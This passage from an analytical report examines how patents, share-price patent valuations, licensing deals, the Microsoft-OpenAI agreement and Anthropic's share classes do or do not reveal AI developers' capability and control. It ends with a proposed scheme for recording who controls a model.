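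To compare companies, Kogan and colleagues divide each company's yearly total by its book assets, the accounting value of what it owns. This adjusts for company size but not for a boom in share prices, because book assets don't rise with them. Dividing by market capitalisation instead, which they say gives similar results, would cancel *M*. But companies with more volatile shares would still look more inventive, because the estimate also rises almost in proportion to *σ_ε*.

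### Critiques and refinements

The most detailed critique is by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, in *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* (2024, revised April 2026). They show that the filter compresses the range of values, so it tends to undervalue the best patents and overvalue the worst. With the 4 per cent noise of the invented example, for instance, the filter would turn Genex's 67 per cent jump into a patent value of about 1 per cent of market capitalisation, before the correction for expected grants.

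Their main objection is to using the results to test whether one kind of patent is worth more than another. The method assumes that all of a company's patents in a given year come from the same distribution of values. It therefore assumes there is no such difference, and will understate any that exists.

Arora and colleagues suggest either generalising the method so that each of two groups has its own distribution, or going back to unfiltered returns, which are noisier but don't impose the assumption. In their data, patents that draw on scientific papers are 1.5 per cent more valuable than others by the original method and 15.0 per cent more valuable by the generalised one. Patents by inventors based entirely outside the United States are 13 per cent less valuable by the generalised method, but unfiltered returns show no difference. A drawback of the generalised method is that the same patent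 gets a different value depending on which two groups the researcher compares.

They also warn against comparing values across companies or industries, which anyone ranking AI developers would have to do, because companies differ in how often their applications succeed and in how volatile their shares are. Another weakness is that the method divides value equally among the patents a company receives in the same week. A company that received patents at Samsung's 2025 rate would get about 136 every Tuesday, all valued identically. Arora and colleagues point to a refinement by Federle, Harhoff and Kreyer (2025), who divide each week's total according to publicly known signs of quality.

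Kogan and colleagues appear not to have published a reply, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their original article. They tried other distributions for patent value and noise, and the resulting estimates were 84 to 99 per cent correlated with the originals. They also conceded that the average value looked a bit high. Their median was $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, whereas inventors in a European survey valued about 68 per cent of patents at less than €1 million.

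The excess may be larger than "a bit". The average filtered return in Kogan and colleagues' data is 0.32 per cent of market capitalisation. If a company matched that average every Tuesday for a year, the patents it received would be worth about 38 per cent of its market value after the correction for expected grants. Kogan and colleagues argue that differences between patents can be informative even if the general level is too high, which is reasonable for many uses.

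Arora and colleagues still recommend the method for predicting later citations, renewals and other outcomes, provided that researchers correct the margins of error. They find that its values predict these outcomes more precisely than unfiltered returns do. In their view, the flaw lies in how some researchers use the estimates.

### The premium on AI patents

Fang and colleagues' study of American and Chinese patents compares the values of AI patents with those of all others, which is one of the uses of such estimates that Arora and colleagues advise against. It starts from about 7.7 million American patents granted between 1976 and 2023 and 5.4 million Chinese patents granted between 2010 and 2023, but only those owned by listed companies can be valued from share prices. Fang and colleagues used existing estimates from Kogan and colleagues for the American patents and calculated new ones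 for the Chinese patents from the share prices of listed Chinese companies.

In both the United States and China, Fang and colleagues found that the average AI patent was worth more than the average non-AI patent in all seven branches of AI they examined. The American premium was largest in machine learning, planning and language processing, while the Chinese premium was largest in language processing, knowledge processing and computer vision. They attribute the higher average values in the United States to differences in market size and capitalisation.

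They show the premium in a chart of averages and don't give a percentage, but other studies estimate its size. Srinivasan (2024) reports a premium of 9 per cent over non-AI patents in the same patent class and industry group. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) finds a premium of 6 per cent outside the information-technology industry. The San Francisco Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* estimates that a company's value rises by an average of $71 million after an AI patent, more than for any other type of patent. A dollar average is hard to interpret, though, because a small percentage rise at a very large company can outweigh large percentage rises at many small ones.

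Company size could also explain part of the premium that Fang and colleagues find. The leading holders of American AI patents are very large companies, and the formula gives high values to almost anything they patent. The understatement that Arora and colleagues describe works in the opposite direction. Comparing AI and non-AI patents owned by the same company in the same year, using the generalised method, would deal with both problems.

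The first published series of patent values ends in November 2010, according to the original study's data page, *U.S. Patent Data 1926 2010*. If Fang and colleagues used that version rather than an extended one, the American premium covers no patents on modern language models.

Investors value Chinese AI patents more than other Chinese patents. Fang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the claim that subsidies and official targets have filled China's patent register with worthless inventions. They reason that investors would take little notice of patents filed only to collect subsidies, and conclude that subsidies alone are unlikely to explain China's AI patenting, at least for listed companies.

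That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The method always produces a value above zero, so the average for Chinese patents had to be positive. In the American data, the median return relative to the market after a grant was −0.09 per cent, yet even patents with negative returns received positive values. Only the gap between AI patents and other patents is informative, and companies could collect subsidies for both kinds. Investors could also welcome a technically useless patent because it brought in a subsidy. A direct test would compare subsidised with unsubsidised patents.

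SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*, a Stanford University research brief, also broadens the claim by saying that the premium extends to patents held by Chinese universities and state-owned enterprises. Fang and colleagues say something similar in their conclusion. Some state-owned enterprises have listed shares, but universities do not, and the study's evidence on universities comes from citations.

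### Whose patents have a price, and what the price measures

An important advantage of this method over counting patents as an indicator of AI capability is that a company can't raise its score much by splitting an invention into several patents, because patents granted on the same day share one total. It could still gain by spreading its grants over more days, since each grant day adds a positive amount.

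This method covers far fewer patents than a patent count does. According to *Science Quality and the Value of Inventions* (2019), values exist only for inventions with an American patent and at least one applicant that was a listed American company. Kogan and colleagues could match a listed company to only 31 per cent of American patents granted since 1926. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2025, so the method cannot value patents granted to either that year. It can value Google DeepMind's patents only through the share price of Alphabet, which makes most of its profit from advertising.

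The three-day window is also a weakness. It starts when the patent is granted, usually some time after the application became public, and investors may need much longer than three days to understand the patent's value. Ahmadi, Kecskes and colleagues (2025), in *Does Corporate Production of AI Innovation Create Value?*, find that producing AI inventions makes companies more valuable, but that investors take years to recognise it. They also find that the gain comes from lower risk rather than higher profitability, so it is a poor measure of what the technology can do.

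A patent can be worth more or less to its owner than its technical importance suggests. Kogan and colleagues note that a patent on a minor advance may be very profitable if it keeps competitors out. An important advance may earn its owner little if others can design around the patent. If the owner keeps the advance secret instead of patenting it, the method cannot value it because there is no grant date.

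## Why leading AI laboratories hold few patents

OpenAI filed 27 AI patent applications in the United States in 2025 and Anthropic filed seven, according to IFI CLAIMS figures that Axios reported. Neither xAI nor the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek filed any. IFI CLAIMS released the figures in July 2026, when many applications from 2025 were still secret, so it probably counted applications published, rather than filed, in 2025. In that case, the zeros for xAI and DeepSeek mostly cover work from 2023 and 2024.

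A company that files no patent applications can still own patents through acquisitions. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of X (formerly Twitter), in March 2025. Twitter had bought more than 900 patents from IBM about a decade earlier. Any still in force are not evidence about xAI's models. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so future patent tables may credit xAI's inventions to SpaceX.

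### Counting the portfolios

Three companies that sell patent analysis have counted all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's patent holdings. Lumenci published *OpenAI Patent Portfolio Analysis* and *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis*, GreyB published *OpenAI Patents* and a companion page on Anthropic, and PatentVest published *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026).

| Owner | Compiler | Date of count | Documents | Families |
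|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | Lumenci | September 2025 | 58 | 38 |
| OpenAI | PatentVest | July 2026 | – | 69 |
| OpenAI | GreyB | 2026 | 140 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Lumenci | September 2025 | 61 | 18 |
| Anthropic | GreyB | undated | 39 | 18 |
| Anthropic | PatentVest | July 2026 | – | about 17 |

WIPO credits OpenAI with 35 "filings" worldwide in late 2025. Elsewhere in the same article, WIPO counts patent families, so the figure is probably comparable with Lumenci's 38.

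Lumenci counts 22 more documents for Anthropic than GreyB does, although both count 18 families. Lumenci includes 24 documents from China, Britain, Japan and South Korea, where GreyB lists none, and six more international applications. GreyB lists seven more American documents and one from Singapore. Lumenci's total also includes nine abandoned or withdrawn applications, whereas GreyB describes all 39 of its documents as active. The family count is therefore safer for comparing Anthropic with other companies.

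Anthropic bought most of its patents. Lumenci classes 60 of the 61 documents as acquired, and 22 of the 39 in GreyB's yearly totals date from before 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. According to PatentVest, patent-office records name IBM on the oldest ones. Many of these cover speech recognition or defences against attacks on neural networks, and they came from IBM's research rather than Anthropic's.

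PatentVest credits Anthropic with about one patent family of its own, covering an agent that operates a computer. GreyB lists nine documents on such agents, so the seven American applications in the IFI CLAIMS figures may be mostly versions of one invention. Oddly, Lumenci treats only one document as originally Anthropic's. Either Anthropic bought most of the agent patents too, or Lumenci's data record some transfers from inventors to their employer as purchases.

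A larger share of OpenAI's portfolio is its own work. PatentVest finds that OpenAI itself filed 49 of the 69 patent families, all since mid-2022, while 16 came from the chip start-up Rain Neuromorphics and four from the database company Rockset. OpenAI also files the same invention in several versions, and PatentVest estimates that the portfolio covers only 34 to 36 distinct inventions.

### What a patent gives away

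If a laboratory patented a training method, competitors could study the published description and look for a variation outside the patent's claims, the sentences that define what others may not do. They could use the method itself in any country where the laboratory had no patent.

A trade secret has no filing fee or expiry date, but it offers no protection against a competitor who discovers the same method independently or works it out from the product. Secrecy therefore suits inventions that customers and competitors can't see.

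*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, the laboratories judged that secrecy had effectively protected about 51 per cent of their new products and patents about 35 per cent. For new manufacturing processes, the figures were about 51 per cent for secrecy and 23 per cent for patents. A training method is more like a manufacturing process than a product, since it stays inside the company that uses it.

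*Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) used nationally representative American data from 2008 to 2015 and found that companies still considered patents less important than trade secrets, trademarks and copyright. However, the few companies that did patent accounted for an overwhelming share of research spending. That makes OpenAI unusual, because most companies with large research budgets patent, even if they value secrecy more.

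Secrecy explains only part of what is missing from OpenAI's patent portfolio. OpenAI published its research on how models improve with size and its early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A published idea becomes prior art, earlier public knowledge that blocks later patents. American law gives inventors one year after their own publication to file for a patent, but PatentVest found no sign that OpenAI filed on either subject.

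### Infringement that nobody can see

A patent is worth little if its owner can't tell who is using the invention. If OpenAI patented a better way of selecting training data, a competitor could use it on private servers, and the finished model might contain no trace of it. OpenAI would need enough evidence to bring a lawsuit before a court could order the competitor to produce its records. An American patent would also be of little use against a company that trained its models in China.

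Product features are much easier to check for copying. OpenAI's patent on plugins, as PatentVest describes it, includes the exact location where a website's owner would post instructions for an AI system. Another patent covers prompt caching, which saves money by reusing work on text a customer has already sent. It includes the 50 per cent discount OpenAI offered for reused text. OpenAI could look for copies of either feature on a competitor's public web pages.

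PatentVest concludes from patterns like this that OpenAI patents its products and has no patents on model architecture, pre-training or alignment (making models behave as intended). The general pattern is convincing, but the conclusion is too absolute. PatentVest itself classifies six documents under model training, scaling and safety, and one of the patents it describes in most detail covers a training method.

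### The publication delay

The usual 18 months between filing and publication makes any count out of date, and the error is largest for companies whose filings are growing quickly. If a laboratory's cumulative filings double every year, the share that outsiders can see is

$$2^{-1.5} \approx 0.35,$$

or about 35 per cent. For a company whose total grows by 10 per cent a year, it is about 87 per cent. A comparison between OpenAI and IBM would therefore understate OpenAI's portfolio far more than IBM's, even if the compiler made no mistakes.

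The delay also weakens the argument that patents reveal too much. Eighteen months is longer than most recent models have stayed at the top of the ECI, so a laboratory could file an application and disclose its method only after others had caught up. Applicants who don't file abroad can also ask the US patent office to keep an application secret until it grants the patent.

PatentVest lists 26 granted US patents as examples of OpenAI's own work. Sixteen carry the code B1, which the US Patent and Trademark Office gives to patents whose applications it had not previously published. OpenAI evidently knows how to keep an application secret until the patent is granted. If it still files few applications on training methods, it probably doubts that it could enforce such patents, or expects the methods to remain valuable after a granted patent would have made them public.

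### When machine learning counts as an abstract idea

American law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, and software patents often fail for this reason. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*. Alice Corporation had patented a way of using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that one party to a financial trade would fail to pay. The Court asked whether the patent was directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it added an inventive concept that turned the idea into something patentable. It held that using an intermediary was an old, abstract idea and that carrying it out on an ordinary computer added nothing inventive.

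In April 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, applied this test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox*. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and choose which programmes television stations would show. The court ruled the patents invalid because they applied ordinary machine-learning methods in a new setting. Recentive's methods retrained the model on new data, but the court found that this is how machine learning normally works. Producing schedules faster than people could was not enough either. The court did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

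In *Ex parte Desjardins*, Google DeepMind sought to patent a way of teaching a model a new task without making it forget an earlier one. The method estimates how much each of the model's parameters matters to the earlier task, then discourages changes to the important ones during training. The US Patent Office's appeal board rejected the claims as an abstract mathematical calculation. In September 2025, a review panel that included the Office's director, John Squires, overturned that rejection, finding that the invention improved how the model itself worked. A separate rejection for obviousness remained in place.

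The Office made the decision binding on its own staff in November 2025 and added it to its guidance for examiners in December. This should make patents on training methods easier to obtain. The decision doesn't bind the courts, though, so a laboratory might disclose a method, receive a patent and then lose the patent in the first lawsuit over it.

Eligibility law probably explains less of the laboratories' low patent counts than it seems to. The *Recentive* ruling most affects companies that apply existing methods to new data, while frontier developers spend heavily on improving the methods themselves. Google is subject to the same law as OpenAI but files far more patent applications.

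The same objection applies to disclosure and detection, because Google has as much reason as OpenAI to hide its training methods and as much trouble detecting infringement. Its larger portfolio probably has more to do with its age, its range of products and the patent lawsuits that large technology companies face.

The gap is also smaller in language models. Buntz (2025), in *AI patent volume*, found that only 2 per cent of Alphabet's 8,573 AI patent publications between January 2023 and October 2024 mentioned large language models or similar terms in their titles or abstracts. That is about 170 documents, compared with dozens of patents of all kinds for OpenAI. However, his search may have missed many relevant patents. PatentVest points out that many of OpenAI's patents call the model a "generative response engine", and a search for "large language model" or "GPT" could miss them.

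### Google's patent on the transformer

In June 2017, researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. This type of neural network processes the parts of a text in parallel and calculates how strongly each part should influence the others. Google had filed its first patent application for the transformer about three weeks before the paper appeared. The Patent Office granted the patent, number 10,452,978, in October 2019. Google owns it, and it should last until 2038 if Google keeps paying the renewal fees.

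Almost every leading language model uses some form of the transformer. The T in OpenAI's GPT stands for "transformer", and Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek build on the same design. Yet Google appears never to have sued a competitor for infringing its transformer patent. It may have licensed the patent privately to some competitors, as large companies often exchange patent rights in confidential agreements. The lack of lawsuits therefore doesn't prove that the patent has had no effect.

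Google has several possible reasons not to sue. The main claim of the 2019 patent describes a network with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that produces the output. GPT models use only a decoder, so their makers could argue that the claim doesn't cover them. Google has later patents in the same family with different claims, but a defendant would probably challenge those as abstract under *Alice*. A lawsuit against OpenAI might also draw in Microsoft, which has a large patent portfolio and could countersue.

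This patent was worth noticing for anyone using patents to identify important technology. It correctly shows where the design came from, although the paper had already revealed that 17 months before the Patent Office published the application in November 2018. The patent would have been a badly misleading guide to control, because Google had legal rights over the design for more than three years before GPT-4 appeared, and they didn't stop OpenAI from taking the lead in capability.

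### Patents for defence

OpenAI's published patent policy commits it to using its patents only defensively. The promise covers parties that don't threaten or sue OpenAI, help others to do so, or harm OpenAI or its users. The last condition is vague enough that OpenAI could probably invoke it against a competitor it wanted to sue. PatentVest also warns that a company that builds a patent portfolio for defence can later use it to attack. This could happen after a change of management or a sale of the patents to a buyer who doesn't feel bound by the policy.

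Defensive patents deter lawsuits because a company that is sued can countersue if the competitor infringes one of its own patents. They do not deter a company that owns patents but sells no products, because such a company has no products that could infringe.

A company building a defensive portfolio needs patents that cover what its likely opponents sell, and it can buy them. Defense is a plausible reason for Anthropic to own IBM's old patents, though Anthropic may have had others. The size of a defensive portfolio depends mainly on how many lawsuits its owner fears, so it is a poor measure of how much the owner has invented.

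### Growing portfolios and early clues

These portfolios are more worth watching than they were two years ago, because a larger portfolio gives outsiders a better chance of spotting a new line of research. GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* listed 37 documents, all American, in its 2025 edition and 140 in its 2026 edition. GreyB reports that OpenAI's applications rose from seven in 2022 to 26 in 2023 and 42 in 2024. Some of the portfolio's growth comes from purchased patents and foreign versions of existing ones, but OpenAI is clearly filing more.

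The best example so far is OpenAI's patent on training a model on video to use a computer. People first label a small amount of video with the clicks and key presses that caused each change on the screen. A model trained on those examples then labels a much larger collection of internet video, and a second model learns to operate a computer from that labeled video. OpenAI filed the application in April 2023, and the Patent Office granted it in January 2024. A year later, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser.

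A patent analyst could therefore have seen that OpenAI was working on computer use well before Operator appeared. But the method closely matches Video PreTraining, which OpenAI had described in a June 2022 paper and used to teach a model to play Minecraft. Reading OpenAI's research papers would have given earlier warning than reading its patents.

Patent applications on finished products usually become public after the product is announced, which is too late to help observers. According to PatentVest, OpenAI filed four applications on its video generator Sora the day before announcing it in February 2024, and one on its Canvas writing tool three days before the launch. The normal 18-month delay would keep the Sora applications secret until August 2025 and the Canvas application until the spring of 2026. OpenAI's application on chip packaging became public in 2026, after OpenAI and the chip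 company Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they were developing a processor together.

Most countries refuse to patent an invention that is already public, so a company that wants protection abroad has to file before launching a product. It has little reason to file much earlier if it is still changing the product. If laboratories file just before launch, outsiders will usually see the product more than a year before they see the patent.

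A low patent count indicates almost nothing about a company's AI capability, because a company with some of the world's best models and a company with no AI research can both have one. It is a better indicator of legal power. OpenAI and Anthropic hold so few patents that they would find it hard to use patent law to keep others from building competing models. If either came to dominate the industry, competition authorities would probably attribute its dominance to its computing power, staff, customers or trade secrets. But a high count wouldn't guarantee legal power, as Google's experience with the transformer suggests.

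## The Microsoft-OpenAI agreement and other separations of ownership from control

Google's patent on the transformer gave it no practical control over OpenAI's models. Microsoft obtained far more through a contract that lets it use the models through 2032, although it did not build them and owns only about a quarter of OpenAI. According to Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), the company holds rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, including models and infrastructure, for use in its own products.

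### The terms of October 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That month OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the two companies signed a new agreement.

Microsoft (2025) valued its stake after the change at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. That percentage treats every security convertible into shares as already converted. Without OpenAI's latest funding rounds, the figure would have been 32.5 per cent.

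The agreement treats models and research methods differently. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. They cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft's rights to research cover the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, as well as models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. These rights were to end when a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. The research category excludes model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models (training them further for particular tasks), and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these.

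Microsoft did not have a secure right to all of OpenAI's capability through 2032. That capability includes unreleased systems, and Microsoft's right to a model that OpenAI kept for its own researchers could end at least two years earlier.

Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two categories. Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025) reports that Microsoft's rights to the weights could end with the panel's verdict. Microsoft's own wording excludes weights from the research category, so those rights more likely end in 2032.

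The agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. It also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models below limits on computing power. Those limits were much higher than the computing power of the systems then used to train leading models, so Microsoft could become a serious competitor using OpenAI's methods. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

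### Who could declare AGI

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The worry was reasonable, because the charter's definition of AGI is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a 2024 press report that the companies had privately agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

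The agreement gave the final decision to an expert panel instead of OpenAI, and it also reduced the consequences of that decision. A verified declaration would have ended Microsoft's research rights, its exclusivity and OpenAI's obligation to share revenue, but Microsoft could still have used the models.

When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that little had changed between them. OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. Azure also remained the only cloud service for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the service keeps no record of earlier requests.

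### The amendment of April 2026

Two months later the companies changed much of this. It was at least their third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). The table compares the October 2025 terms with those that Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, 2026.

| Subject | October 2025 | After a verified AGI declaration, under the October terms | Since April 2026 |
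|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive rights | Rights through 2032, no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive rights through 2032 |
| Research methods | Rights through 2030 at the latest | Rights end | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sale of model access to software developers | Azure only | Azure's exclusivity ends | Any cloud; OpenAI products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue | Sharing ends | Same percentage through 2030, with a total cap |

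Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times report republished by the Irish Times, puts both companies' payments at 20 per cent before the change. It also reports that Microsoft will have a non-exclusive licence "after 2032", but the companies' own announcement, which is the better guide to the terms, says that licence lasts through 2032.

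The Irish Times reports that the companies scrapped the AGI clause. Willison reaches the same conclusion from one phrase in the announcement, that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention the expert panel, so the contract could still give it a small role. But the panel no longer appears to have anything important to decide, because Microsoft's licence is already non-exclusive and the payments don't depend on AGI.

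Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research are less certain. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was winding down transfers of frontier research to Microsoft, except where Microsoft needed the research to sell products. Microsoft will therefore probably lose access to OpenAI's newest methods well before 2030, though it should still receive the models that OpenAI brings to market.

Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI has not changed in step with its rights. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that the stake fell from about 27 per cent in October 2025 to 25 per cent in June 2026 and 24 per cent in September. The important change came in a single day, when an amendment ended Microsoft's exclusivity but left its shares untouched. Measuring Microsoft's control by its stake would miss this change and show only a slow decline.

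### Licensing the technology and hiring the leaders

Microsoft has also obtained AI technology by paying a start-up for a licence and hiring the people who built it. The start-up remains a legal entity and often keeps its product. It can pass much of the money to its investors, who get a return much as they would from a sale. Google and Nvidia have made similar deals. The companies did not publish full terms, and the prices below come mostly from press reports.

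| Deal | Reported price | Rights acquired | People hired |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models | Co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology | Co-founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and part of the research team |
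| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence to some of its programming technology | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and some researchers |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence to its technology for running AI models | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff |

In all four cases the start-up remained free to license the same technology to others. The buyer was probably paying largely for the people. Shazeer, for example, was one of the inventors of the transformer and had left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI. A licence alone would have given Google Character.AI's existing models, but not Shazeer's help in building the next one.

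The Windsurf deal also shows how one company's licence can hinder another's purchase. OpenAI had earlier agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. The purchase reportedly failed in part because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property might have extended to Windsurf's technology, and Microsoft sold a competing programming assistant. Days after Google hired Windsurf's leaders, another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, including its product and brand.

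### Why the usual records miss these transfers

The US Patent and Trademark Office keeps a public register of patent assignments, which are transfers of ownership. A non-exclusive licence does not change a patent's owner, and the parties don't have to register it. Patent data would therefore still have listed Character.AI as the owner of its existing patents after Google obtained the right to use its technology. The register also does not cover the weights, the code or the departing researchers' knowledge. If those researchers make patentable inventions at Google, the applications will name Google, but they will become public only after the usual delay.

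Merger data have a related gap. Commercial databases record purchases of companies, shares or assets, and American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large acquisitions. Non-exclusive licences and hiring normally don't count as acquisitions under those rules. A researcher who relied on completed mergers would record Cognition as the acquirer of Windsurf and might leave out Google.

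Regulators can treat a deal as a merger even when no company changes owner. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, was a merger under British law. It cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition. The authority's case file therefore records a transfer of capability that a search for changes of ownership would miss, but that record exists only because the authority chose to investigate.

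Coding these deals as full acquisitions would also be a mistake. Groq continued to run its cloud service under a new chief executive, and Character.AI kept its chatbot business. Each buyer gained the right to use the start-up's technology but could not stop the start-up from using it.

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The best official evidence on such private rights comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can compel companies to supply information for studies of an industry. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the separate partnerships Amazon and Google have with Anthropic.

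The staff found that the cloud companies received significant equity and, in some cases, a share of the developers' revenue. They also obtained rights to be consulted, to limit some of the developers' decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers committed to spending a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services, and in return got computing power, sometimes at a discount. The partners also exchanged technical and business information that neither would normally give to a competitor.

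The staff raised three concerns about competition. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to obtain, make it expensive for a developer to change its cloud supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors couldn't get. The staff described these as possible effects and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

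The most useful finding for measuring control is that many of these rights came from contracts. A list of shareholders would have shown that Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, but not what each could learn about its models or restrict in its business. Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement since the FTC staff described it, so the FTC report is better evidence of which rights to look for than of who holds them now.

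### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic separates votes from economic rights, which are claims on the company's profits and value, within the company itself. It filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq in October 2026, and its registration document, *Form S-1* (2026), sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share | Yes |
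| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trust is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic. The directors it elects will make up a majority of the authorised board. The founders' share, which will be the only Class F share, will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes in elections for the other directors. Anthropic plans to issue it just before the listing.

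The effect on ordinary investors is easy to calculate. If an investor owns a fraction *e* of the company's economic value, all of it in Class A, and Class A as a whole accounts for a fraction *a*, the investor's share of the general vote is

$$v = 0.499 \times \frac{e}{a}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Class A accounts for 70 per cent of Anthropic's economic value and Class N for 30 per cent. A pension fund with 7 per cent of the value, all in Class A, would have about 5 per cent of the votes. A technology company with 15 per cent of the value, all in Class N, would normally have no votes. If the founders also owned 5 per cent of the value through Class A, their share of the votes would rise from 50.1 per cent to about 53.7 per cent.

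An observer who judged control by shareholding would therefore rank the technology company above the pension fund and the founders, and would leave out the trust. The observer could also assume that having many shareholders means power is widely shared. The Class F share alone adds 50.1², or about 2,510 points, to the HHI of general votes, however many investors hold the rest. Even that figure understates the founders' power, because a holder with 50.1 per cent of the votes can win every simple-majority vote alone.

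It is harder to say whether the founders or the trust has more control. The trust chooses most of the directors, and the board can normally replace a chief executive. But two of the founders run the company day to day, and trustees who meet occasionally will depend on them for much of their information. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar provision remains after the listing, the founders' votes would matter a great deal in using or blocking it.

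The same error arises in a simpler form with OpenAI. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft was its largest shareholder, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held slightly less, at about 26 per cent. Ranking the two by their stakes would put Microsoft first, even though the Foundation had the right to appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company.

Measuring control by shareholding also causes problems when one company holds stakes in several developers. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic for the quarter to June 2026, so it owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing frontier developers. Dividing capability by shareholding would credit Microsoft with a portion of each company's models, even though its right to use OpenAI's models comes from a licence, not from its shares.

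Shareholdings are still good evidence of who stands to profit, although here too contracts can matter as much. Infobae reports that Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of its sales. The money came from cloud bills and revenue-sharing payments, not dividends. Investments by such partners can also affect a developer's valuation.

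### Coding who controls a model

A researcher can avoid most of these errors by recording control separately for each model on a stated date, with five entries:

1. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. If a second organisation did substantial further training, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, both belong in this entry.
2. The holders of the weights are the organisations that have a working copy. A legal right to the weights is not proof of possession, so the coder should note which of the two the evidence supports.
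3. The licensees are the outside organisations with a right to use the model, together with the scope of the right, its end date and whether it is exclusive. Ordinary customers don't belong here. For an open-weight model, the entry is everyone who meets the licence conditions.
4. The voting controller is whoever can choose most of the developer's directors. If a different party can decide other stockholder votes, the coder should name both.
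5. The compute suppliers are the companies whose machines train or run the model.

Each entry needs a source and a date. Companies' filings and announcements should take precedence over press accounts, and missing facts should stay marked as unknown. Filling a gap with the largest shareholder's name would repeat the error the procedure is meant to prevent.

The table applies the procedure to the commercially released models of OpenAI and Anthropic in late October 2026. The entry for Anthropic's voting controller assumes that the listing goes ahead as planned.

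| Entry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Holders of the weights | OpenAI; Microsoft has rights to them and probably holds copies, since it runs the models on Azure | Anthropic; what its cloud partners hold is unknown |
| Licensees | Microsoft, non-exclusive, through 2032 | Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell access; whether they have wider rights is unknown |
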